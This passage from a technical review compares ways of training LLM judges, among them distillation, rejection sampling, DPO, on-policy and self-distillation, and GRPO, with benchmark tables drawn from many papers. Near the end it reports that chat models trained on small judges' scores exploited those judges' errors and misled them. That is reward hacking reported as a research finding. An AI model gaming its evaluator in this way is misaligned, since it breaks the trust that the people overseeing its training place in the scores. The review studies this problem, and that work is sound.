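Others objected to the test or to the conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, pointed out that a model with many attempts can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and the right answer, the trained models still did better than the original models. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual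 and on more varied tasks, and found that it could solve problems the original model never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggested how these results might fit together. In their controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added new ability when the problems were just beyond what the model could do, and otherwise mainly improved its use of the ability it already had.

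The objection from Wen and colleagues applies especially strongly to judges. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would reach the correct one at least once in ten attempts for 99.9% of pairs. Whether a judge is right at least once in many attempts therefore doesn't measure its ability, and someone would have to check its reasoning.

A majority vote is a more useful test. If a judge picks the right answer in 60% of its judgments of a pair, the majority of many judgments will almost always be right, and if it does so in 40%, the majority will almost always be wrong. Reinforcement learning that only sharpened the judge's existing tendencies would affect single judgments similarly, with more pairs right in both orders, more wrong in both orders, and fewer in between. J4R's results match this pattern. Voting over 30 of J4R's judgments raised its JudgeBench score further,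 from 56.86 to 64.94, but Xu and colleagues do not report a vote for CompassJudger-7B before training. If that vote also scored about 57, EIS-GRPO would have taught the judge to match in one judgment the accuracy it could already reach by voting over 30. That would be valuable, because one judgment takes far less compute than 30, but it would not be a new ability.

TIR-Judge is the best candidate for a case where training taught models something new, because the untrained models did worse with code than without it and the trained ones did much better. But fewer than 5% of the untrained 8B model's programs had syntax errors, so it could already write working code. Training may mainly have taught it when to write code and what to check.

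On roughly one in eight of the hard programming problems in *JURIST*, the untrained 8B model chose wrongly in all eight of its judgments. GRPO has no correct judgments to reinforce on those problems unless training on other problems leads the model to produce some. A teacher that can solve them could supply a correct judgment immediately.

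## Methods between imitation and reinforcement learning

SFT on a teacher's judgments and reinforcement learning on the judge's own differ in who writes the training text and in what scores it. A developer can change either one separately:

| Method | Who writes the judgments | What scores them |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation by SFT | Teacher | A check of the verdict |
| Rejection sampling | Student | A check of the verdict |
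| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probability for each token |
| Self-distillation | Student | The student's own probability for each token when it has extra information |
| GRPO | Student | A check of the verdict, compared with other judgments of the same pair |

### Keeping the student's correct judgments

In rejection sampling, the judge writes several judgments of each pair, a script discards those with the wrong verdict, and the judge is trained on the rest with SFT. The updated judge then writes new judgments for the next round. The judge no longer has to learn from a teacher's unfamiliar text and is no longer limited by the teacher's ability, but it still can't learn from a pair it never judges correctly.

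Repeating the process compounds the effect of filtering. The judge from the earlier example checks the working half the time and guesses the other half, so 62% of its correct judgments involve checking. If SFT reproduces that proportion, the judge will check 62% of the time after one round of training, 72% after two, and 91% after five. A teacher's stored judgments go through the filter only once, so the effect doesn't compound.

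*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), an early example from Meta, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge without human preference labels, using the altered-request method that J1 later adopted. The judge wrote 15 judgments per pair, and each round restarted SFT from the original Llama. Its RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 in five rounds, but 8.5 of those 12.9 points came in the first round. A different model, Mixtral, apparently wrote the judgments for that round, so most of the gain came from ordinary distillation.

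The later rounds did not improve the score on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which was 78.5 before training, 82.6 after the first round and 81.0 after the fifth. Results were better on HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human ratings. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 56.5% to 60.6%, and average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. These figures imply that the share judged wrongly in both orders fell from 25.5% to 18.6%.

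### Salesforce's larger version

The J4R researchers later used rejection sampling to train a family of judges called FARE. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say they chose this method because a teacher's text is unlike the student's, results depend heavily on the choice of teacher, and reinforcement learning takes too much computation to run on millions of examples. They collected 2.5 million examples, a third of them pairwise comparisons. The judge wrote four judgments for each example, and a script randomly kept one of the correct ones. They trained the 8B judge in about 50 rounds of 50,000 examples and the 20B judge in about 10 rounds of 250,000.

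Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate, this takes less than a twentieth of J4R's computation per example, because the judge writes four judgments instead of 32 and trains on only one.

The next table shows the results. JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench require the right verdict in both orders, while PPE and RM-Bench show each pair once.

| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE | RM-Bench | Average positional consistency |
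|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard chat version | 52.27 | 43.56 | 64.8 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| Starting point of FARE-8B | 48.29 | 40.59 | 60.5 | 78.1 | 72.6 |
| FARE-8B | 55.71 | 51.05 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, starting point of FARE-20B | 59.43 | 50.51 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 77.8 |
| FARE-20B | 64.29 | 57.05 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 82.9 |

FARE-20B is the cleaner test because no teacher wrote any of its judgments. It improved on every benchmark. Its gain of 2.7 points on PPE, which has roughly 12,700 pairs, can't come from consistency alone.

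Xu and colleagues found the standard chat version of Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they built FARE-8B from the base model and first trained it with SFT on judgments from a teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The finished judge beats the standard chat version on the two benchmarks that require a correct judgment in both response orders and falls slightly behind on the two that don't, so its advantage is probably mostly consistency between orders.

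Writing out its reasoning did not help FARE-8B either. It scored higher on all five pairwise benchmarks when asked for a verdict alone, with a score of 60.00 on JudgeBench. But FARE-20B did worse without reasoning on four of the five, and its score for finding the first wrong step in a mathematics solution fell from 84.4 to 73.3.

FARE shows that SFT can improve a judge on hard reasoning pairs. It doesn't show that avoiding teacher text caused the improvement, because the models, data and learning rate also differed from those in the earlier Salesforce experiment. FARE's learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the SFT run that made CompassJudger-7B worse. FARE's ablations vary the share of verdict-only examples and the order of the data, but not the source of the judgments.

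### Pairs the student can't judge

Rejection sampling drops a pair if none of the judgments is correct, and getting a correct one can take many attempts. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), the student and a second model both write candidates that give a verdict on a document and quote the evidence. One attempt from each model produced a correct verdict for 86.2% of the training examples. For each remaining example, the student made 32 more attempts and the second model made eight. This raised coverage to 96.5% and left 253 examples with no correct verdict.

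Sampling more attempts keeps more of the hard examples but also admits more lucky guesses. A judge that can only guess will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, and almost always in 15. Unlike GRPO, rejection sampling does not penalize the wrong guesses. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* adds a second check, which ranks the surviving candidates by how well their quotations match the source, but there is no equally simple check for a mathematics judge.

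### DPO on the student's own judgments

Discarded judgments can be useful as bad examples. To train a judge called Con-J, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, had Qwen2-7B-Instruct judge each pair of answers eight times, then used DPO to make its correct judgments more likely relative to its incorrect ones. If all eight verdicts agreed, there were no correct and incorrect judgments to compare, so they told the model which answer to favour and had it write one judgment for each side.

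They tested the judge on the developers' own preference data:

| Training | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on its own correct judgments | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| DPO with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

SFT added less than two points in each subject, as expected, because SFT barely changes a model when it trains on text the model wrote. FARE may have gained more because it repeated the process many times. DPO also lowered the probability of the wrong judgments, and it produced most of Con-J's improvement.

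When GPT-4o rated Con-J's judgments from five stages of training, the reasoning became more correct as the verdicts improved, but it matched the verdicts less well. Ye and colleagues suspect that the match worsened because the labels cover only the verdict. In one test problem, soldiers had laid 350 metres a day for three days and had to finish a 2,000-metre line in two more. One answer gave 700 metres a day and the other gave the correct 475. Con-J chose 475 but called the other answer "accurate" and never mentioned its arithmetic error.

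Con-J has no teacher whose ability could limit the student's. It only partly solves the text problem, because a model that knows the answer in advance may write reasoning it would never produce unaided. The model also writes its judgments before training, and in *Retaining by Doing* a student still forgot other skills when it trained on its own old text. Con-J's results may not carry over to hard pairs. In tests reported in *CompassJudger-2*, the public version scored 87.1 on RewardBench but 38.06 on JudgeBench.

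### Extra weight on the verdict

CompassJudger-2 is trained on judgments written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so both proposed causes still apply. It is sometimes grouped with these methods because it combines rejection sampling with a "policy gradient" loss, a term from reinforcement learning. That loss addresses the dilution problem described earlier, in which a one-token verdict has little effect in SFT.

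The version that worked best is a margin loss on the verdict token:

L_margin = max(0, 10 − log π(correct verdict) + log π(wrong verdict))

If the student gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, the ordinary SFT loss on that token is 0.01, but the margin loss is 5.4. The margin loss reaches zero only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 times more likely than the wrong one.

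The margin loss makes the student's verdict more certain after reasoning the teacher has already written. The student never trains on its own reasoning, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. GRPO, by contrast, rewards the student's reasoning when it leads to a correct verdict.

The margin loss raised the 7B judge's average over four benchmarks from 69.90 to 72.11. About two-thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, RMB. On JudgeBench, the score rose from 61.77 to 63.06, a gain of eight pairs out of 620 that could be due to chance.

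The score before the margin loss is more interesting because the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 23.23 on the same test. SFT on filtered judgments from a 72B teacher therefore seems to have produced a very large gain. Two things weaken this result. The J4R paper reports 38.86 for the same untrained model, although on a smaller set of pairs. The training data also includes answers to questions from a dataset that the paper calls MMLU but cites as MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, so some test questions may have appeared in training.

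### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a judgment, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In the Thinking Machines post *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) compares this to having a chess coach grade each of your moves, SFT to watching a grandmaster, and reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and finding out only who won.

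The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence. At each position it is

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ π_S(v) log [π_S(v) / π_T(v)]

where π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token v, given everything the student has written so far.

In the number-base example, suppose the student has written "base 49 is" and gives "invalid" a probability of 0.7 and "valid" 0.3. The teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.95), or 1.50. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.14. This training corrects the wrong word, whereas GRPO would lower the probability of the whole judgment.

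The KL divergence between teacher and student depends on the order of the two models. SFT on a teacher's text approximates the forward divergence, KL(π_T ‖ π_S), which is large when the student assigns low probability to the teacher's wording. The reverse divergence, KL(π_S ‖ π_T), weights each token by the student's probability, so a phrase the student would never write adds almost nothing to the loss. But the loss is still high when the student writes a phrase to which the teacher assigns low probability, even if the phrase is correct.

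This removes most of the unfamiliar-text problem, because the student learns what to write after its own mistakes. How much it learns depends on the teacher. If the student has wrongly written that 49 is invalid, a teacher that tends to catch errors may favour "wait" as the next word, while one that doesn't will build on the statement and favour the verdict that A is better.

The teacher's ability still limits the student's, and more strictly than in ordinary distillation, because the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly and no label check removes the teacher's mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was hardly better than the student in the Salesforce experiment, so the student would have gained little from it. It would also have been awkward to use because its Llama tokenizer splits text differently from the student's Qwen tokenizer.

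On-policy distillation can take less computation than reinforcement learning because the teacher gives feedback on every token. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per judgment, and about half a bit if the judge is right 90% of the time. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026) reports Thinking Machines' finding that on-policy distillation matched a model trained with reinforcement learning in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation. This requires a stronger teacher that already exists. The paper also cites a finding that the method works only if the teacher and student tend to favour similar next tokens and the teacher knows something the student doesn't.

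In one of Lu's experiments, training an internal assistant on new knowledge damaged its earlier behaviour, and on-policy distillation restored it. Lu did not test judges, but a developer might be able to repair a judge in the same way after harmful SFT, with the original judge as the teacher.

### A controlled test on rerankers

The nearest controlled comparison comes from search, where a reranker sorts a list of documents by their relevance to a query. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli, 2026) compares several ways of training a student with 1 billion parameters to learn from a teacher with 4 billion. The scores are nDCG for the first six results, and the unfamiliar queries come from eleven other datasets.

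| Training | Familiar queries | Unfamiliar queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.712 |
| Imitating the teacher's stored scores | 0.761 | 0.721 |
| Imitating the teacher's preferences between pairs | 0.751 | 0.742 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the student's rankings | 0.748 | 0.739 |
| Rewarding the student's rankings by the teacher's scores | 0.762 | 0.767 |
| The teacher itself | 0.742 | 0.688 |

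The reward method and the imitation of stored scores did equally well on familiar queries, but the reward method led by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale on unfamiliar ones. The same kind of reward scored only 0.736 when the rankings came from the teacher instead of the student, so having the student produce the rankings helped.

But that wasn't enough by itself. The method in the fourth row is the closest to on-policy distillation as Thinking Machines describes it, and it gained only 1.7 points over imitation of stored scores. One possible reason is that matching makes the student copy the teacher's exact preferences, including mistaken ones, while the reward only requires a ranking that the teacher would score well. For judges, this suggests that a developer without labels could have the teacher score whole judgments instead of separate tokens.

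The student beat its teacher, mainly because the teacher failed badly on two of the eleven datasets and the student did not copy those failures. On the full benchmark of 126 tasks, the reward method's lead over stored scores shrank to 2.4 points and its lead over matching to 1.5. Prabhakar and colleagues ran most versions only once. Rerankers don't write reasoning, so they can't be used to test whether on-policy training prevents one mistaken sentence from leading to another.

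### The same model with extra information

The teacher can be a copy of the judge itself. In self-distillation, one copy receives extra information and scores every token the other writes.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation to fix a flaw in rewards based only on the verdict. When two chat answers differ in accuracy, style and length, the verdict often depends on which criterion the judge weighs most heavily. GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same credit, so it doesn't single out the choice of criterion as the mistake. Human annotators often write a sentence or two explaining their choice, but GRPO doesn't use these explanations.

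The researchers therefore show the annotator's explanation to the teacher copy and train the student copy with the reverse KL divergence. In one example, the explanation said that an answer "correctly includes" something. At the point where the judge had to name a criterion, the student gave no option a high probability, but the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97. Text that names and defines criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens in a sample of judgments but 44.4% of the loss, so a large share of the training signal falls on the text it should target.

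The second part of the method leaves out most of this signal. For each token, the researchers calculate the entropy shift

ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

where H = −Σ p log p measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Suppose the student is split evenly between four criteria (H = 1.39) and the teacher gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each (H = 0.17). Then ΔH is 1.22, because the explanation has made the model more certain. If the student has settled on "Originality" and the explanation makes the teacher consider several alternatives, ΔH is negative. The method drops the 70% of tokens with the highest ΔH. Hong and colleagues argue that the dropped tokens teach the judge to memorise a particular word, while the others keep several relevant criteria open.

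These are the results for a 30B judge. The overall score averages RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and the other columns show individual categories:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Factuality | Staying on topic | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GRPO variant | 80.3 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 87.4 |
| Self-distillation on all tokens | 80.2 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 81.4 |
| Self-distillation on selected tokens | 82.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 85.7 | 84.2 |

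Self-distillation did better where the choice of criterion matters, and reinforcement learning did better on this mathematics test, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. The overall pattern was similar for a 4B judge, which scored 76.1, 77.7 and 79.0.

The choice of tokens seems to matter. Keeping a random 30% gave 79.6 overall, and keeping the 30% with the highest ΔH gave 79.2. The explanation about memorising words is less certain, although judges trained on the selected tokens used a wider range of criteria. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because dropping 70% was the best of four settings tried on these same benchmarks. Dropping 50% gave only 80.7.

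Self-distillation largely removes both proposed causes. The student writes the text, the teacher has the same vocabulary and tendencies, and no outside model limits performance. The limits are now how well the model can use the extra information and how much of that benefit training can transfer. Rezaei and colleagues measured this for models that write medical and scientific answers. Showing a 7B model the grading criteria raised its score on medical questions by 45 points, while self-distillation raised it by about 12 when the model was tested without the criteria. Across four models, the average gains from self-distillation nearly matched those from GRPO, and training required no calls to a judge.

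The extra information can also leak into the text. A teacher that has seen the criteria may favour phrases that refer to them, which make no sense when written by a student that hasn't seen the criteria. Leaving the hidden reasoning out of the loss improved results by 2 to 4 points for models that reason before answering. This remedy would not suit a judge, because its reasoning is the text that self-distillation is meant to improve.

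For hard mathematics pairs, a worked solution is the natural extra information to give the copy of the judge. If the copy could see why 49 is a valid base, it would assign a low probability to the exact word where the student denied it. This could help even on pairs that the student gets wrong in every attempt, where GRPO and rejection sampling have no correct attempt to reinforce. Hong and colleagues trained on short explanations of human preferences, so their mathematics scores don't measure how well worked solutions would work.

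## When teacher judgments help or are needed

Many developers first fine-tune the student on a teacher's judgments, called a warm start, and then use reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train it on its own judgments. Xu and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning but did not run one after the other on the same pairs. Most studies that have done so got their best results from the combination, and in one of them reinforcement learning alone made the judge worse.

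### What a warm start gives reinforcement learning

GRPO can only reinforce what the judge already does sometimes. Suppose a judge checks the working in 1% of its judgments and relies on appearance in the rest. A group of seven judgments then has a 7% chance of including at least one check, so training rarely has a sound judgment to reward. If training on a few thousand teacher judgments raises the share with checks to 20%, that chance rises to 79%.

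In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give much the same reason for their warm start. They write that weaker models trained with reinforcement learning alone often fail to find good criteria for judging chat answers. Their judge first classifies each question as reasoning or chat. If it is a reasoning question, the judge solves it before comparing the answers. If it is a chat question, the judge writes its own criteria and gives each one a weight.

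One of their test questions asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without a teacher gave its weights to relevance, coverage and clarity, and chose the answer that listed more symptoms. The judge with a warm start gave accuracy the largest weight, objected to two symptoms on that list, and chose the other answer, which was the right verdict. (One of the two was vision loss, a recognised complication of the disease, so part of the reasoning was doubtful.)

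The warm start also made training steadier. When Chen and colleagues trained a 14B model with reinforcement learning alone, its reward fell sharply near the end. After a warm start, the reward rose smoothly throughout.

They also argue that training shouldn't stop at the warm start, because filtered teacher data underrepresents the cases where a shortcut fails. Suppose that choosing the longer answer gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 pairs. A teacher that sometimes relies on length might be right on 95% of those 80 and on 60% of the other 20. The filter keeps the correct judgments, 76 from the first group and 12 from the second. Pairs that expose the shortcut now make up 14% of the training data instead of 20%, so the student gets less evidence against it. Reinforcement learning uses all 100 pairs and penalises the student when the shortcut leads it to a wrong verdict.

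RM-R1's own data largely avoids this problem because Chen and colleagues repaired the failed judgments instead of discarding them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first version of each judgment, and about 25% were wrong, mainly on harder chat questions. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each failed judgment with the correct verdict and had it write a corrected one. This kept the hard pairs, but about a quarter of the reasoning came from a model that had been given the answer.

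### How much the warm start adds on general benchmarks

Chen and colleagues used fewer than 9,000 pairs for distillation and about 64,000 for reinforcement learning. These are the RewardBench scores for judges trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Distillation only | – | – | – | – | 89.0 |
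| Reinforcement learning only, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only, full prompt | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Distilling the teacher's judgments clearly helped by itself, improving the judge by 3.2 points. It added much less as a warm start for reinforcement learning. With the same prompt, the combination scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning alone, about half the gain from the better prompt.

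In Chen and colleagues' table, distillation lowered the reasoning score by 1.1 points, although they write that it improved performance in every category. The chat score rose by three points, or about 11 of 358 pairs, which recovered most of what reinforcement learning alone had lost there. The warm start therefore seems to have protected the judge's performance on ordinary chat, with no sign that it helped with reasoning.

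The study also tests whether the teacher's reasoning adds anything to the labels. A judge trained only on the labels averaged 76.6 over three benchmarks, and one trained on the full teacher judgments for the same pairs averaged 79.2. The difference was 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB, a broad test of helpfulness and safety. But the label-only judge also had to give its verdicts without reasoning, so the gain could come from reasoning before answering, regardless of who wrote the training text. Training a third judge on the student's own correct judgments would separate this effect from that of the teacher's reasoning.

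Teacher text that isn't about judging can help as well. Chen and colleagues also started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on about 800,000 examples distilled from its reasoning model R1, and applied only reinforcement learning. The 32B judge scored 91.8 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, compared with 80.2 for the judge built on the ordinary chat model. At 7B, the mathematics score was 83.9 compared with 67.0, but the average over the three benchmarks was almost five points lower, so a small judge can evidently become much better at checking mathematics while becoming worse at most other things.

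Results from other work are mixed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to resist biases. SFT alone barely reduced the paper's measure of bias, and most of the improvement came from running GRPO afterward. GRPO alone also helped, but less than SFT followed by GRPO. TIR-Judge, by contrast, did about as well without a teacher as with one.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a possible drawback of warm starts in customer-support agents. An agent trained with GRPO from an off-the-shelf model answered more requests in text than one with a warm start, but it matched the intended kind of response less often. The paper suggests that SFT passed on the teacher's preferences about when and how to respond, and that GRPO only partly changed them. A warm start could give a judge lasting biases from its teacher in the same way, but the experiment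 didn't test that.

### Medical judgments, where reinforcement learning alone did harm

The strongest result in favour of a teacher comes from medicine. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge answers to five kinds of task. PICO answers list the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes in a clinical trial, and MedCalc answers fill in a clinical formula from a patient's notes. The other three kinds are multiple-choice questions.

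A script altered known answers and scored the results, so the labels came from neither people nor the teacher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 48,000 judgments that passed checks of the format and verdict, and reinforcement learning used about 27,000 pairs. In the test, each judge assessed every pair three times, and the majority verdict counted:

| Task | Pairs | Untrained | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL | Teacher |
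|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | 187 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MedCalc | 839 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| MedBullets | 308 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| **Average of tasks** | | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

SFT improved the judge on every task, while reinforcement learning alone made it worse on every task. There is less evidence that adding reinforcement learning after SFT helps. The combination scores 0.02 higher than SFT alone when each task counts equally, but when each pair counts equally, both are right about 79% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning helped on PICO and MedCalc but undid the gain from SFT on MedQA, which has the most pairs.

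de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the model needs some knowledge of the field before reinforcement learning can work. One MedCalc pair shows how this might happen. The two answers are identical except that one gives a man's adjusted weight as 52.35 kg and the other as 52.7 kg. To choose between them, the judge has to know the usual formula for ideal weight, which for a man is 50 kg plus 2.3 kg for each inch above five feet. A judge that doesn't know the formula can only guess, and rewarding a lucky guess won't teach it. A teacher's judgment can simply state the formula.

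Missing knowledge would explain why reinforcement learning failed to help, but not why it did harm. Bad formatting wasn't the reason, because outputs without a readable verdict made up only 3.6% of that judge's errors on average. The starting model can't be the whole reason either, because J1 trained the same Llama model with reinforcement learning alone and improved its accuracy. De Oliveira and colleagues also used J1's prompts and default settings.

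The cause may therefore be something about the medical pairs or the implementation. The researchers also tried Qwen models with the same training software but left them out because many of their outputs broke the required format. This is a reason to repeat the experiment with other software before concluding that medical judges need a teacher.

### Similar agreement, very different results in use

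Researchers at Meta and Yale chose a setting where the teacher is right by definition. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, small Qwen3 judges learned to score answers from 0 to 9 as gpt-oss-120b would. That model supplied the reasoning for distillation, the labels for reinforcement learning and the scores for the test. The next table shows agreement with it on 738 new examples, where 100 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones:

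| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | 89.34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | 85.99 |

Most of the combined method's improvement came from distillation. The researchers found that the reinforcement learning that followed mainly improved the format, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. Their reward probably contributed to this, since it penalizes invalid outputs much more than small scoring errors. A valid score ŝ receives 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the teacher's score, and an invalid output receives −1. A score that is off by one point therefore still receives about 0.99, and one that is off by two receives about 0.95.

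Suppose a group of eight has four outputs that are wrong by one point, three that are wrong by two, and one that is malformed. Their advantages are +0.40, +0.35 and −2.64 respectively, so training strongly discourages the malformed output but hardly distinguishes one-point errors from two-point errors. If 5–10% of outputs are malformed, between a third and just over half of all groups contain at least one.

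Distillation was also the cheaper of the two training stages. Two or three passes over the teacher's judgments took roughly 160 to 240 processor-hours, while the best reinforcement learning runs took about 640 to 1,280. (This leaves out the cost of having the teacher write 164,000 judgments.)

The length of the teacher's reasoning mattered a great deal. gpt-oss-120b can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the researchers trained an 8B judge on each:

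| Teacher's effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Distillation helped only when the teacher reasoned at length. At medium effort, the distilled judge did no better than the judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, and at low effort it did worse. Part of the benefit must come from the student also reasoning longer when it judges, so the table doesn't isolate what the student learned from the teacher's text.

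The researchers then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three chat models. Whichever judge they trained with, the models eventually got nearly full marks from it. When the judge had learned by reinforcement learning alone, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the models eventually fell, because the models were exploiting the small judge's errors. With the distilled 4B and 8B judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

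The 4B judge that failed and the one that worked differed by less than one point in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b. A 14B judge trained to give scores without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the distilled 4B judge did (87.82), but models trained with it still exploited its errors. Agreement on ordinary answers therefore does not reliably predict how a judge will behave when another model is trained to maximise the score it gives.

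The chat models trained with the distilled judges succeeded by misleading judges, including gpt-oss-120b. Their success is therefore not clear evidence in favor of distillation, and may partly mean that the distilled judges shared their teacher's weaknesses. Distillation was also not enough when the judge was too small. Chat models trained with a distilled 1.7B judge still got worse by gpt-oss-120b's standard, though less severely than those trained with a 1.7B judge that didn't reason.

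### Steadier verdicts after distillation

Distillation doesn't always make verdicts depend more on the order of the answers, although SFT did in the Salesforce experiment. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a test that measures a judge's consistency without labels. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders. Instability is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes which answer the judge prefers.

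In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table compares two trained judges, M-Prometheus and JudgeLRM, with the Qwen2.5 chat models they started from:

| Judge | Training | Instability, easy | Instability, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 0.530 | 0.687 |
| M-Prometheus-3B | Distillation | 0.245 | 0.490 |
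| JudgeLRM-3B | Reinforcement learning | 0.515 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 0.429 | 0.815 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Distillation | 0.213 | 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.369 | 0.643 |

The distilled 3B judge became much steadier on easy pairs, while JudgeLRM-3B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, barely changed on average and got worse on hard pairs. JudgeLRM-3B's changes on easy pairs varied widely by subject, with instability falling from 0.450 to 0.323 in mathematics but rising from 0.661 to 0.778 on questions about staying on topic. On hard mathematics pairs, JudgeLRM-7B was steadier than the distilled 7B judge, with instability of 0.404 against 0.491.

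This comparison of training methods is not controlled, because the judges also learned from different data. M-Prometheus was trained on 480,000 multilingual examples and JudgeLRM on another dataset, and Feng and colleagues attribute JudgeLRM's poor results to biased labels in that dataset. Low instability also doesn't mean that the verdicts are right, since a judge that called every pair a tie would score a perfect 0. Across thirteen general models, though, instability closely tracked error rates on RewardBench 2. On hard pairs, even the distilled judges were about as unstable as a judge that picked one of the two answers at random each time, which would score 0.5.

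### Why these results differ from J4R's

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. J4R's starting model, CompassJudger-7B, had already gone through distillation, so its reinforcement learning also had a warm start, and the distillation that failed was a second round.

The conditions also differed in several other ways:

| | J4R's SFT run | RM-R1 | Meta and Yale | Medical judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
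| Student before training | 7B judge, already distilled | 32B chat model | 4B and 8B models able to reason | 8B chat model |
| Teacher | Llama-3.1-70B, about one point ahead of the student | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, right on about 75% of pairs, with corrections by o3 | gpt-oss-120b, right by definition | Claude Opus 4.6, 14 points ahead of the student |
| Labels | Answer keys | Existing preference data, including code with inserted bugs | The teacher's own scores | Scripted comparison with known answers |
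| Test data | Harder pairs, partly from the same question source | Other public benchmarks | Held out from the training collection | Held out from the same five tasks |
| Peak SFT learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵, on a small set of added parameters |

**The student's starting skill** is the most convincing explanation. The other students were general models with little or no specialised training as judges. A high learning rate is not enough by itself to cause the damage, because the Meta and Yale judges were trained at the same SFT learning rate as the Salesforce judge, usually for two or three passes instead of one, and still learned well. None of these studies tested the effect of starting skill directly by distilling the same judgments into both a finished judge and a chat model.

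**Teacher strength** probably matters, but in the medical results a bigger lead over the student didn't consistently bring a bigger gain. The teacher, Opus 4.6, was 25 points ahead on MedBullets, where SFT added three points, and five points ahead on PubMedQA, where SFT added four. The largest gain, six points, was on MedCalc, where the teacher led by 14.

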